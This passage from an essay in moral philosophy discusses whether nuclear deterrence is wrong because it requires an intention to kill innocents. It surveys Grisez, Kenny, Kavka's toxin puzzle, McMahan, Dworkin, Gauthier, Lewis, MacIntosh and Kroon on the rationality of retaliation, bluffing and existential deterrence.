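The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez drew a harder conclusion than Ramsey. Grisez (1982) held that the trouble with the American deterrent was the precise intent to kill that its threat included, not that the weapons were deadly or nuclear, or that the country used them to deter. In a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he said that everyone who shared this intent should repent and help at once to dismantle the deterrent, and that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify keeping it.

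Grisez later made the case at length with two other Catholic philosophers, Finnis and Boyle, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). According to The New York Review of Books, they faced a dilemma because common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviet Union but also forbids any intent to kill the innocent. *Just Say No*, an unfriendly review in Crisis Magazine, reported that they accepted that deterrence had helped to prevent a war. But they thought it inevitably relied on a threat to kill innocent people, by striking cities or in a final act of retaliation, and therefore on a conditional intention to murder. Aiming the missiles at military bases would not remove that intention if the state still relied on the prospect of civilian deaths to frighten its enemy.

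James Turner Johnson, reviewing the book in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found its argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He objected that it merges the immunity of noncombatants, a rule of war with a particular history and prudential reasons behind it, with the absolute command not to slay the innocent. This objection mainly challenges the first premise. If Johnson is right, the ban on some nuclear strikes may be less than absolute, but it would still be wrong to intend any strike that is wrong to carry out.

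### What an intention does before anyone acts

All these defenders judge the intention by the act and ignore what Kavka called its autonomous effects, which it has whether or not the act is performed. Kavka raised this objection to a 1965 essay in which Kenny had already used the principle against deterrence. He wrote that such an argument at best presents one side of a moral paradox, and at worst applies the principle in exactly the sort of situation where it is most doubtful.

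Paskins's argument runs into the same difficulty. Someone who has decided not to beat a man up normally doesn't have to decide separately whether to intend it. But a defender in a Special Deterrent Situation still has to decide whether to intend to retaliate, because her enemy may respond to that intention long before she has any occasion to act on it.

An absolutist can accept all this and still keep the principle. She can grant that a wrongful intention may do good, as a murder may, but she denies that the good can justify either. Kavka's point therefore shows that following the principle may mean losing some good, but it does not refute the principle.

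*The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* notes that a strict utilitarian has no reason to accept the principle. A doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), disagrees. It starts from Kavka's claim that a rational and morally good person cannot form the intention. A country that needs the intention would then need a corrupt leader, and the dissertation argues that consequentialism could never justify seeking one. It may be wise to avoid such a leader, since someone willing to massacre cities is presumably dangerous in other ways. But that is a judgement about consequences, which could change with the circumstances, whereas the dissertation claims that the principle holds in all situations.

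### Is deterrence as bad as nuclear war?

McMahan asked the principle's defenders whether the ban on the intention is as absolute as the ban on the act. If it is less absolute, a supporter of deterrence can admit that the intention is bad but argue that peace and freedom justify it. If it is equally absolute, deterrence is wrong whatever the consequences, but then, McMahan argues, running a successful deterrent must be just as wrong as using the weapons.

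His reasoning starts from ordinary duties. Murder is worse than lying, and fewer things could release someone from the duty not to murder. In general, the more serious a wrong is, the fewer conditions could make it permissible. Nothing can release anyone from an absolute duty, so on this reasoning every breach of an absolute duty is equally wrong.

An absolutist might reply that two equally wrong acts can still differ morally. Killing a hundred people does more harm than killing one and may show greater depravity, though both are absolutely wrong, and the same could be true of nuclear war and deterrence. McMahan accepts this but thinks the absurdity remains, because the Deontologist's Argument is about the intrinsic character of acts and still implies that a peaceful deterrent is intrinsically as wrong as a massacre.

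He adds that many supporters of the argument don't seem to believe this themselves. The American Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill the innocent and still gave deterrence a conditional acceptance. Paskins asked for deep unilateral cuts instead of immediate disarmament, and compared the West to a man in an adulterous affair whose mistress might kill herself if he left abruptly. Nobody who thought deterrence as wrong as burning cities would propose to give it up by degrees. (The charge does not touch Grisez, who demanded that it stop at once.)

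Dworkin argued that two acts can both be absolutely forbidden without being equally wrong. It is impermissible to play Russian roulette with a baby whether the pistol holds five bullets or six, but someone who had to choose should choose five. Nothing could justify either act, but using six bullets is worse. This seems right, and it allows an absolutist to say that deterrence is forbidden without saying that it is as bad as nuclear war.

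### Two countries and a bluffer

McMahan also has counterexamples that don't depend on ranking wrongs. He imagines two small, undemocratic countries, Sinceria and Incertia, which face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument and deliberately leave undecided whether they would retaliate, though they know that under pressure they might. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack Incertia.

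Incertia can be more likely than Sinceria to commit the massacre. McMahan gives no figures, but suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent for Sinceria and 10 per cent for Incertia, and that the chance of retaliation after an attack is 90 per cent for Sinceria and 40 per cent for Incertia. Sinceria then has a 0.9 per cent chance of committing the massacre, and Incertia has a 4 per cent chance. Yet by the Deontologist's Argument, only Sinceria is in the wrong.

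Kenny could reply that Incertia's leaders are at least willing to fire, since they have not ruled it out, and that this willingness is wrong too. That reply avoids acquitting them, but it doesn't explain why the more scrupulous country seems, if anything, worse.

In his other case, McMahan imagines that he heads a nuclear state. He finds the use of nuclear weapons so abhorrent that he knows he would never fire them, and nobody else can. A nuclear attack on his state is very likely if he renounces deterrence, but the chance is negligible if he bluffs. To protect the bluff, he has to deceive his own officers, who sincerely intend to fire if he gives the order. Bluffing would save millions of lives with no risk that his state would fire its weapons. By the Deontologist's Argument, the policy is still wrong because it leads the officers to form the forbidden intention. McMahan thinks it would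 be his duty to bluff.

Dworkin replied that the officers intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. They give up some of their moral independence, but so does everyone in an army. The leader himself is not prepared to hurt any innocent person, and Dworkin thought he should be judged on that. The distinction between obeying and intending to retaliate seems weak for officers who have trained for years to carry out one particular order, and these are the officers Kenny described as willing to massacre.

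McMahan had anticipated a related defence, that a leader cannot be at fault for what the officers intend because they are free agents. By the same reasoning, citizens who demand a nuclear deterrent would not be at fault for what their leaders intend. Under the Deontologist's Argument, the leaders of a democracy would then be at fault, but its voters could insist on the policy without doing wrong.

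### Needing the innocent to be in danger

Dworkin is an unusual critic of McMahan because he agrees that deterrence is wrong. He also agrees that the risk to innocent people matters, but he thinks intention matters too. To separate risk from intention, he compares two imaginary defences that each deflect half of an enemy's incoming missiles.

The "autoretaliator", a device he took from Kavka's later work, sends the missiles to enemy cities chosen in advance. The "bounce-back" shield returns each missile to its launch site, and many of the enemy's launch sites happen to be near cities. The two devices could put the same number of civilians in the same danger.

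If the enemy disperses the population of its cities, the owner of the autoretaliator must find new targets or his threat is empty. His plan works only while innocent people are in danger, so he must act to keep them in danger. If the enemy moves its launch sites away from the cities, the owner of the shield need do nothing. He foresaw the danger to civilians, but his plan did not depend on it. Dworkin concludes that a state may install the shield but not the autoretaliator. The same reasoning explains the case of Ramsey's babies, since that scheme would also fail once the babies were safe.

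The distinction has awkward results. Dworkin accepted that the shield would be permissible even if it deflected missiles onto Switzerland, since the aggressor's civilians are no more to blame for the attack than the Swiss. He left open whether a state could turn back a missile aimed at a city of 80,000 people if it would land on a city of 8 million.

The Wrongful Intentions Principle infers that an intention is wrong from the wrongness of the act. Dworkin also thinks that justification sometimes runs the other way, from the threat to the act. A government might announce that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents. Without the announcement, it would have no right to take money for this purpose from a driver who had injured nobody. But the driver knew the rule, could easily have avoided the penalty, and had no right to drive drunk. The government may therefore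 make the threat, and because the threat is permissible, the government may also carry it out.

Enemy civilians who play no part in the attack, by contrast, have done nothing that would entitle anyone to threaten them, so in Dworkin's view it is wrong to bomb them because it is wrong to threaten them. He reaches the same verdict on deterrence as Kenny but does not derive it from the principle.

### Do intentions decide what people may do?

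Some philosophers have since gone further than Kavka and argued that intentions rarely, if ever, determine whether an act is permissible. The best-known statement of this view is T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Scanlon argues that someone who asks whether she may do something should look at the reasons for and against doing it, and that her own intention is not normally one of them. He thinks her intention matters more to how others should judge the way she decided.

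Anton Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, defends a strong version. He separates three things people may mean when they call an act wrong: that one must not do it, that others may blame the person for it, and that it shows a bad character. He considers a man who sticks pins into a doll, mistakenly believing that this will kill his enemy. One might say that his act is permissible because it harms nobody, but that he deserves blame and has a flaw in his character.

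The same separation weakens the case for the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The would-be murderer whose victim has a heart attack may be as bad as a real one, but that is a judgement about him, and it doesn't show that there is a separate rule against intending to do wrong. On this view, a government's right to send out submarines and warn its enemies depends on the dangers and benefits of doing so. The prime minister's private resolve matters only as far as it affects those dangers and benefits.

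Markoč bases his case on the failure of attempts to show that intentions make a difference, and he does not claim that this is conclusive proof. He also finds fault with the most prominent arguments on his own side, including the claim that people can't choose their intentions.

Daniel Farrell, as Pustoszkin reports him, exempts intentions from moral rules for a different reason. He thinks forming an intention is more like coming to hold a belief than like choosing an act, so only the person, not the forming of the intention, can be good or bad. This fits some of what Kavka says about the defender who cannot intend to retaliate just by deciding to. It fits less well with a government that plans and trains for years to build a settled readiness to fire.

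Dworkin's two devices are a problem for the view that intentions don't matter, because they seem to carry the same risk and yet differ morally. A defender of that view could answer that the risks are the same only at first. The owner of the autoretaliator will aim at civilians again each time they become safer, while the owner of the shield won't. The autoretaliator owner's plan therefore affects the danger, and one can object to that danger without a separate rule about intentions.

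### The people who bear the risk

McMahan rejected the Deontologist's Argument without approving of deterrence. He replaced its principle about intentions with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks such a wrong in one's name. Any nuclear deterrent that the citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that their government will use the weapons with their authority, so it is wrong, other things being equal, for them to support it. The wrong they risk is a deliberate one, as it is for Kavka's youth when he joins a violent gang.

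The new principle deals better with McMahan's own cases. Given the invented figures, it counts more heavily against Incertia than against Sinceria. It also permits the leader to bluff, although his citizens, who don't know that he is bluffing, could not properly support him. Since the principle is not absolute, good enough consequences may outweigh it.

A threat can lower total expected deaths while raising the risk to one group. In the invented country used to illustrate Kavka's paradoxes, a sincere threat cut expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million. Expected deaths among the country's own people fell from 10 million to 1 million, but expected deaths on the other side rose from zero to 1 million.

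Dworkin asks how a state could justify its nuclear threat to the civilians it endangers. It can't tell them that the threat protects them from its own missiles, since disarming would do that with certainty. The best it could say is that nuclear weapons prevent conventional wars in which even more of them would die, and he doubts that anyone has the evidence to show this. He also objects on moral grounds that the state would be endangering foreigners for their own good, against their will and without giving them any control over its power. He adds that people who accept the dangers of road traffic would not accept an institution that killed as many people on purpose.

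Kenny thought that people who talk of "the risk of war" make a further mistake, which is to treat nuclear war like a storm or a flood, when it takes more than one side to fight it. An attack may come whatever the victim does, but the victim chooses whether to retaliate. Suppose that nuclear war is ten times as bad as conquest, that disarmament makes conquest virtually certain, and that deterrence carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. Deterrence then comes out ten times better, but this calculation leaves out the victim's choice. How much danger the policy poses to the enemy's civilians depends on whether a leader who had sincerely threatened to retaliate would still do so after the threat had failed.

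## Can it be rational to carry out the threat once deterrence has failed?

Kavka, Kenny and McMahan all hold that it would be wrong for the leader of a devastated country to retaliate. David Gauthier asked instead whether it would be rational, counting an act as rational if it serves the agent's own ends, whatever they are. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out after an attack. On this view, retaliating would be rational if adopting the policy was, so a rational leader could intend to retaliate, which Kavka thought she could not do.

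A person can be rational in this sense and still act immorally, since their ends may be wicked. But Lewis points out in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that rationality and morality coincide when a person's ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them inefficiently. A leader who wants as few people as possible to die in a nuclear war has such an end.

### From the policy to the act

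Gauthier considered a state that would most like there to be no nuclear strike and, failing that, as few strikes as possible. It should adopt a policy of retaliation if it can expect a better outcome with the policy than without it. To put this in symbols, let p be the chance of an attack with the policy and q the chance without it. Give peace a value of 1, an attack followed by retaliation a value of 0, and an attack without retaliation a value u somewhere in between. The expected value is 1 − p with the policy and 1 − q + qu without it, so the policy is better when

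p < q(1 − u).

In the invented country, an attack alone would kill 100 million people and an attack followed by retaliation would kill 200 million, so u is one half. Without the policy, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent. The policy is therefore worth adopting if it reduces that chance to below 5 per cent, and here it reduces it to 1 per cent.

Kavka could accept all of this. The dispute is about Gauthier's next step, that an act inherits its rationality from the policy or disposition that led to it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, calls this the Inheritance Principle. Gauthier and Kavka agree that nobody can rationally intend an act they believe is irrational. Kavka argues that because retaliating is irrational, a rational person can't intend it, while Gauthier argues that because intending to retaliate is rational, retaliating must be rational too.

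This looks like wishful thinking. It would help the leader if retaliation were rational, since her enemy would then take her threat seriously, but that doesn't make it rational. Gauthier had a better defence, which compares two kinds of agent. One does whatever is best at each moment. Nobody fears her threats, because everyone knows she will drop them if they fail to deter. The other chooses the best disposition to have and then acts on it without reconsidering. She can expect to do better, and Gauthier saw no reason to call her irrational for acting in the way that makes this possible. She also took the 1 per cent chance of 200 million deaths into account when she chose her disposition.

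The philosopher Mark Vorobej objected in 1986 that Gauthier's own test gives a different answer after an attack. As MacIntosh explains it, the leader can ask again, before she fires, which disposition is best. In the invented country, the disposition to retaliate reduced expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million before the attack, but afterwards it raises deaths from 100 million to 200 million. If she should act on the best disposition, she should now adopt a peaceful one and hold her fire. And if she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to retaliate even before the attack.

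Gauthier thought that recalculating in this way counts the harm of failure twice. MacIntosh disagrees, because the earlier calculation included the chance that the threat would prevent the attack, and that chance is gone. He finds no principled reason for the leader to act on the disposition that was best before deterrence failed rather than the one that is best now.

### Two acts and one person

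Gauthier argued that it is inconsistent to approve of the policy and condemn the retaliation. Lewis did both, and saw no inconsistency because intending to retaliate and retaliating are different acts. Kenny inferred that the intention is wrong because the act is wrong. Gauthier reasoned in the opposite direction, from the intention to the act, as Dworkin did from the threat to the penalty in his example of the drunk drivers. Lewis refused to infer either verdict from the other. He added that, sadly, in such cases the act one should perform might cause the act one shouldn't.

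This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. A doctor may be right to prescribe a drug that has a small chance of making the patient violent, even though the violence would be bad if it happened. But the doctor and the patient are different people, whereas the same leader forms the intention and carries it out. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, reads Gauthier as relying on this difference, because it seems odd that a leader could become irrational by following through on a rational intention without changing in any way herself. Kroon answers that a rational person normally rejects such vicious and useless acts, so forming the intention already threatens her integrity.

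Lewis took the point about the single person seriously, so he accepted that missile crews ready to carry out a useless massacre would be both benefactors and fiends. He would not condemn the crews merely for being vengeful. He thought people could hardly love their country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies, and he could not bring himself to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen. But only a small part of nuclear revenge would fall on the leaders who ordered the attack and their loyal followers. Most would fall on people Lewis called the enemy's "powerless and disaffected slaves".

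Lewis's refusal to pass a single verdict on the crews reminded him of a case that the philosopher Philippa Foot had once put to him. In it, a Nazi believes he has a duty to kill Jews and resists every temptation to neglect it. Lewis recognised the man's steadfastness and detested his beliefs, but declined to judge him overall.

He also compared the crews to someone who gives the Devil his soul in exchange for the salvation of seven others. On Christian assumptions, that person has made the greatest possible sacrifice and has also become a hater of God. Lewis thought a Christian should reject the story because the Devil cannot grant salvation. He thought the paradoxical picture of American deterrence was just as false.

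#### What it takes to implant an intention

Lewis conceded in a footnote that there was more to say for Gauthier's view. An intention seems to be a combination of beliefs and desires about one's own future acts, so someone can't implant one in herself just by saying "I shall." She has to give herself a desire that will move her to act when the time comes. Once she has that desire, acting on it is a rational way to satisfy it. So if it was rational to implant the intention to retaliate, and she succeeded, it seems rational to retaliate.

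Lewis answered that this is rational only in a minimal sense. Suppose a leader has given herself a desire for revenge but still wants as few people as possible to die. If she fires, she satisfies that one desire at the expense of nearly everything else she cares about. And even if a desire to massacre civilians might give her a motive for doing it, it would not make it right.

### A million dollars for an intention

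Kavka published a much less dreadful case in *Analysis* in January 1983, and the blog post *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes its terms. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. He offers you one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He will pay you in the morning, hours before you are due to drink it, and you are then free to change your mind and keep the money. He will use a brain scanner to check whether you have the intention, and the rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for failing to drink.

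Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, but wanting the money isn't enough to make you intend to drink the toxin. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will have no reason to drink and a reason not to, because the toxin will make you ill. You know this tonight, so when you try to form the intention at midnight, you expect not to drink and can't sincerely make up your mind to do it.

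Kavka compared intentions with beliefs. A large reward might make someone wish she believed the earth was flat, but it wouldn't give her evidence that it is. In the same way, a reward for intending to do something is not a reason to do it, and people can't form an intention at will when they see no reason for the act.

Drinking the toxin is not immoral, and even a perfectly selfish person would have trouble intending to do it. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on moral goodness, which might have seemed to explain why the rational and morally good defender could not form the intention to retaliate. The puzzle also removes the uncertainty about whether deterrence will work, because the billionaire will definitely pay anyone who has the intention.

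The toxin puzzle is also a hard case for Gauthier's 1984 argument. The plan to drink is clearly worth adopting, since it brings a million dollars in exchange for one bad day, so by the Inheritance Principle it should be rational to drink. Someone who reasoned this way would collect the money, but she would then have to drink the toxin with the million already in the bank, and it is hard to see what reason she could give herself for doing so.

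### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's argument but accepts his conclusion. He thinks everyone in the dispute falsely assumes that a rational person has to choose an intention or an act while her preferences stay fixed. He argues that if a leader could achieve what she wants by wanting something else, it would be rational for her to change her preferences.

At first she wants as little harm as possible. She sees that this wish puts her country in danger, because it would stop her from retaliating and her enemy knows it. So she acquires new preferences. She still wants as little harm as possible unless there is an attack, but if there is one, she wants retaliation above everything else. This change serves her original aim. After an attack, retaliation serves her new aims, so she can rationally intend it beforehand and rationally carry it out afterwards.

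This avoids Vorobej's objection, because when the leader reconsiders after the attack, she no longer has the preference that would give her a reason to relent. It also deals with Lewis's footnote, because she has revised her whole set of preferences so that revenge fits into it, rather than adding a stray desire for revenge to an otherwise humane set.

MacIntosh argues that people can get what they want by ceasing to want it. He imagines an offer to give you something you badly want, but only if you come to want very badly not to have it. If you manage the change, you will get the thing but won't enjoy it. To anyone who finds this strange, he replies that a preference can be satisfied without anyone being there to enjoy the result. People make wills because they want their families to have their money, although they know they will be dead when their families receive it.

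The example of the will shows that a person can sensibly aim at something she will never enjoy, but not that she can choose her preferences. The toxin puzzle gives some reason to doubt that she can. If the prospect of a million dollars can't produce an intention to drink, it is not obvious how it could produce a desire to drink. The leader would probably need something like Kavka's programme of re-education to change her preferences. In that case, MacIntosh has shown at most that she would be rational after corrupting herself. He says he is concerned only with rationality in the sense of serving one's preferences, and leaves it to another paper to argue that the new preference would not be morally monstrous.

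### Fragile rationality

Kroon thinks a leader can form the intention to retaliate without corrupting herself. He agrees with Kavka and Lewis that the policy may be rational although retaliating would not be. But he denies that only an irrational person could adopt it.

Kroon argues that a person can be rational now even if she is disposed to act irrationally after an attack. A glass can be fragile even if a physicist can describe strange conditions in which it wouldn't break. Likewise, a person may be fully rational now although she would behave irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Kroon also imagines a woman called Smith, who will become psychotic if a certain terrible thing happens to her. Her enemies leave her alone because they know that her psychosis would have disastrous consequences for them. Smith therefore acts sensibly when she learns of a cure and declines it.

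But Smith doesn't intend to do what she would do when psychotic, and Kroon admits that the leader has a deterrent intention only if she decides what to do based on her own commitments. The natural objection is that if she imagines an attack and reasons from those commitments, she will conclude that retaliation is useless and decide against it.

Kroon answers that this leaves out emotion. When the leader imagines that an enemy has destroyed her country, after all she did to show how much she cared about it, she becomes angry. She no longer much wants to do what is best for anyone, and she decides to fire, although she knows this would be irrational. Her anger comes from her love of her country, so the person she imagines is recognisably herself, unlike the psychotic Smith. She then gets the weapons, or keeps the ones she has, and makes sure that no long review would delay their use. Her enemies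 understand anger too, and can see that a rational person might lose her self-control in such circumstances.

This helps explain why someone who could never win the billionaire's money might still be able to deter an attack, since people have a natural urge to take revenge but no such urge to drink toxin. It also suggests a limit to what a state can deter. Kroon notes that people watching violent films feel braver than they would probably be in real life, and that anger on behalf of an ally may be an equally poor guide to what they would do. He thinks this was always the problem with the American promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Western Europe.

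If the enemy attacks and the leader fires back, she will have acted irrationally. Kroon accepts this and calls it bad luck. Another leader with the same thoughts and feelings would remain fully rational if her enemy never attacked, because she would never have to act on them. He compares this to moral luck, the idea that how good or bad a person is may depend partly on things she can't control.

Kroon's account is weakest on whether his leader really has an intention to retaliate. He says that she accepts that retaliating would be stupid, has a stable preference for serving her real ends even after an attack, and will hold her fire if she remains rational. This sounds more like a warning that she might not be able to stop herself than a decision to retaliate. Kroon partly concedes this, suggesting that even if her state of mind isn't a rational intention, it may be enough for a serious threat,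 which is what most supporters of deterrence say they want.

### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier no longer believed that a failed threat could make retaliation rational. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he says that his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier papers, including the one on deterrence. Kroon quotes him as holding that it "would not be rational for a person to execute an apocalyptic threat", even if she had reasonably expected to do best by making it. He also concluded that a rational person can't form some intentions that would benefit her, which brings him close to Kavka.

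MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, contrasts Gauthier's 1984 theory, on which it can be rational to carry out threats, with his 1994 theory, on which it can be rational only to honour assurances. One can see why Gauthier would want to keep the assurances. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier had long argued that people must act morally in order to act rationally, while conceding that acting morally may be worse for them. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own may be tempted to stay at home once his crop is in. If he keeps his word, he is still better off than if the two had never made the agreement. But a leader who retaliates after her threat has failed would have done better never to have made it, since she has suffered the attack and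 added a second massacre to it.

### Binding the act instead of intending it

MacIntosh noticed that a small change makes the toxin puzzle easy. If the billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who drinks the toxin right now, anyone who wants the money has an excellent reason to drink it, and can form the intention and act on it at once. He compares this to a leader who can press a button that guarantees retaliation if an attack comes. She has a reason to press the button now, so she doesn't have to intend an act that she will later have no reason to perform.

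Intending to retaliate and arranging for retaliation are therefore different acts, and a rational person may be able to do one but not the other. Whether it is rational to intend an act depends on what the act itself would achieve, while whether it is rational to arrange for it depends on what the arrangement would achieve, including the chance that the retaliation will never happen. In the invented country, the arrangement would reduce expected deaths as much as a sincere intention does, and there would be no further decision after an attack that could change the calculation. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's 1984 reasoning makes sense only if a prior commitment ensures that the retaliator will carry out the threat.

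Lewis mentions automatic retaliation as one of several ways to deter without a conditional intention, in which case his paradox would not arise. But a leader who relies on it can't disown the retaliation. MacIntosh gives the example of a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup and repents after the victim has eaten it, when there is no antidote. He made no further choice to kill, but he still killed freely when he served the soup. If retaliation follows automatically from something the leader did in peacetime, people will have to judge her by what she did then.

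She also gives up the chance to relent. Suppose that a leader who sincerely intends to retaliate would still relent half the time. If her threat deters as well as the button does, leaving a 1 per cent chance of an attack, expected deaths are 1.5 million, compared with 2 million with the button. But if her enemy suspects that she might relent, and the chance of an attack rises to 2 per cent, expected deaths rise to 3 million and the button is better.

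## Can a state deter without intending to retaliate?

A leader who wants to remain free to relent might look for a threat that deters the enemy without requiring her to intend a massacre. If one exists, the third premise of the Deontologist's Argument, that credible deterrence needs a real intention to retaliate, is false. She could then accept the Wrongful Intentions Principle without exceptions and still keep the weapons.

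### Bluffing

A leader's bluff can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes it, or is at least unsure enough to stay afraid. She must therefore keep her real intention secret despite the leaks and espionage that the state in Kavka's example feared.

In the invented country, a sincere threat leaves 2 million expected deaths. A successful bluff leaves 1 million, but a discovered one leaves 10 million, so bluffing does better than a sincere threat if the chance of discovery is below one in nine. One leader who confides in nobody might keep the secret that well for a few years. A state that made bluffing its permanent policy would have to tell each new leader about the bluff, or hope that each reached the same decision alone.

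McMahan objects that the mere possibility of a bluff does not excuse a policy. There has to be some reason to think that the leaders are bluffing, and he saw none in the case of Ronald Reagan, whose administration he accused of sponsoring mass killing in El Salvador without any qualms. He added that Harry Truman, in some ways a more morally sensitive man, had ordered the destruction of two Japanese cities under much less provocation. His view of Reagan tells us little about other leaders, but any leader would find it difficult to meet his demand for evidence, because evidence good enough to convince a worried citizen that the threat is a bluff would also convince the enemy.

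### Whose intention counts as the state's?

If McMahan is right that the enemy would soon discover a bluff involving people at every level of command, even a bluffing leader needs crews who sincerely intend to fire, and her private decision not to retaliate absolves only her. In his 1987 book, Kavka makes a similar point about leaders who secretly adopt a more restrained plan. Their officials, missile crews and citizens would still believe that the policy was unrestricted retaliation, and would remain in "nuclear sin".

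Kavka gives two examples in which a state's intentions can't be found by adding up those of its members. In the first, a country has enough shelters for everybody and every citizen is resolved to help get people into them, but nobody has made a workable plan and an attack would obviously cause chaos. The country therefore doesn't intend to protect its people in this way. In the second, every member of a society secretly opposes retaliation but thinks that everyone else supports it. The society intends to retaliate even though none of its members does, because enough of them would still do their part. They would feel their comrades' expectations and assume that someone else would press the button anyway.

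Kavka therefore suggests that a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it can do it, has plans to do it, and would probably carry out those plans. He offers these conditions as sufficient for a collective intention, without claiming that they are necessary.

If the British prime minister's letter forbids retaliation and the submarine commander would obey it, Britain has the missiles and the plans but probably wouldn't fire, so it doesn't meet Kavka's last condition. But the letter has no effect while the prime minister's appointed deputy is alive, and the deputy, who may not know about the bluff, could order retaliation. A leader's bluff can therefore change what the state would do only to the extent that the leader controls the weapons.

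Some Catholic writers located the intention in the organisation. McCormick's *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention* reviews their debate around the time of the American bishops' letter of 1983. Michael Novak held that a deterrent has an objective intention, a readiness for use, whatever the individuals who run it want. Francis Meehan similarly thought that chains of command, operating procedures and computers have a built-in intention beyond any individual's control. McCormick replied that a system gets its purpose from people, and asked what sense it makes to build one that is ready for use if its builders are absolutely unready to use it. This is a fair objection to Novak, who used the idea to justify the deterrent by its good purpose. It is less of a problem for Kavka's account, which is about what people would do with the system.

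### Leaving the decision open

Under what Kavka calls a No Intention policy, a state keeps both weapons that would survive an attack and plans for using them, but its leaders don't decide whether to retaliate unless an attack comes. The crews must still be ready to obey an order to retaliate, and the enemy must believe that the leaders might give one. The leaders don't have to lie about their intentions, as long as they don't promise to retaliate.

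McMahan answers this proposal much as he answers the bluff. He sees no evidence that actual leaders are undecided because of moral scruples, and the crews still intend to retaliate. He also thinks the policy is incompatible with democracy. Politicians could hardly run for office on a promise not to decide, and a military that told its officers not to think about what they would do if the order came would undermine its own deterrent. Voters who support nuclear deterrence therefore authorise their leaders to intend retaliation, and can't assume that their leaders don't intend it. Britain's letters weaken this argument a little, because voters there can support the deterrent without knowing what the prime minister has written. But they still support a policy under which the letter may order the commander to fire.

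It is also unclear whether indecision is morally better than a sincere threat. Kavka asks what the undecided leader would do if an attack came. If she would retaliate, her values seem no better than those of a leader who decided in advance to retaliate. If she would refrain, her values may be better, but she might not know that she would refrain. A citizen who thinks the country would certainly retaliate anyway could reasonably find her policy of staying undecided hypocritical.

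Under Kavka's conditions, the state may intend to retaliate even while its leader is undecided. It has the weapons and the plans, and the leader's values or the workings of the command system may make retaliation likely. Kavka cites experts who doubted that existing systems could maintain nuclear restraint even during an alert. If they were right, a leader who decided against retaliation might not be able to stop it. Indecision changes the state's intention only if the leader would probably refrain and could make everyone else refrain.

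### Relying on the weapons alone

The bluff and the open decision both seem to depend on what the enemy thinks about the leader. Existential deterrence relies on the mere existence of usable weapons, without a settled intention to use them. The enemy only has to believe that some weapons would survive its attack and that somebody might fire them. If an attacker stands to lose a thousand times what it could gain, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand should be enough to deter it, on the simple model of deterrence. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis sides with McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser who wrote about this kind of deterrence. Lewis thought that the owners of such an arsenal had no trouble "looking scary".

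McCormick reports that the Jesuit theologian John Connery sought a moral escape in the idea that possession deters by itself, without any express intention to use the weapons. Walter Sullivan protested that the bomb exists only to be used if necessary. Another Jesuit, John Langan, argued that if a state firmly intended never to use its nuclear weapons in any foreseeable circumstances, keeping them would be useless, irrational and needlessly provocative. Quinlan, who defended deterrence, saw the same difficulty in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). Anyone who thinks that use is always wrong but possession can be right has to explain how it can be legitimate, and effective, to maintain "a capability which must never be used".

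Dworkin describes a purer version, in which the state makes clear that it has no definite plans. He thinks this carries a lower risk of retaliation than a sincere threat but a higher one than a bluff, and finds it morally problematic to the extent that the state leaves retaliation open. It is also hard to imagine with real weapons, because a submarine can't retaliate unless people have chosen targets, prepared orders and trained a crew, and the enemy's fear depends on their having done so. Once they have, the leader must either intend to use the weapons, intend not to, or leave the matter undecided. Existential deterrence is therefore mainly a claim about how little the enemy has to believe to be deterred, and doesn't settle what anyone intends.

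If the claim is true, it still undermines the third premise, because a state could give up its intention to retaliate without losing much protection. Kavka accepts that the nuclear powers of his day were cautious enough to make this plausible. He worries about later leaders who enjoy risk, or who face a crisis where every alternative looks terrible. Nuclear deterrence must never fail, and a state that relied on a weaker threat might not strengthen it in time, just as the Western democracies were slow to recognise the danger from Hitler. He therefore thinks it reasonable to prefer the stronger threat unless a weaker one has clear moral advantages.

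Lewis was much less worried. He pointed out in 1984 that the American arsenal had been puny 35 years earlier compared with the current one, and he thought it had still deterred Stalin. But when a war doesn't happen, nobody can tell which part of the threat prevented it, or whether any part did.

### Aiming only at military targets

A state could also sincerely threaten to do only what would be right. The leader and the crews would then have a permissible intention. The threat would deter only if the enemy believed it would lose more from even a restrained strike than it could gain by attacking. Under one such policy, which Kavka calls Scrupulous Retaliation, the state would answer a nuclear attack with limited strikes on military and economic assets far from cities.

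Lewis defended a broader policy of this sort, and thought the United States already had it. He called the paradoxical picture of American deterrence "completely bogus". He argued that a president could never be sure that a counterattack would achieve nothing but vengeance, so it might be a reasonable gamble, for instance to stop the war or limit the enemy's power afterwards. He thought the people in charge should intend to counterattack only if it would be right, and only in a way that would be right. The missile crews would know even less than the president, but they would be right to obey him because his orders would be their only hope of acting together.

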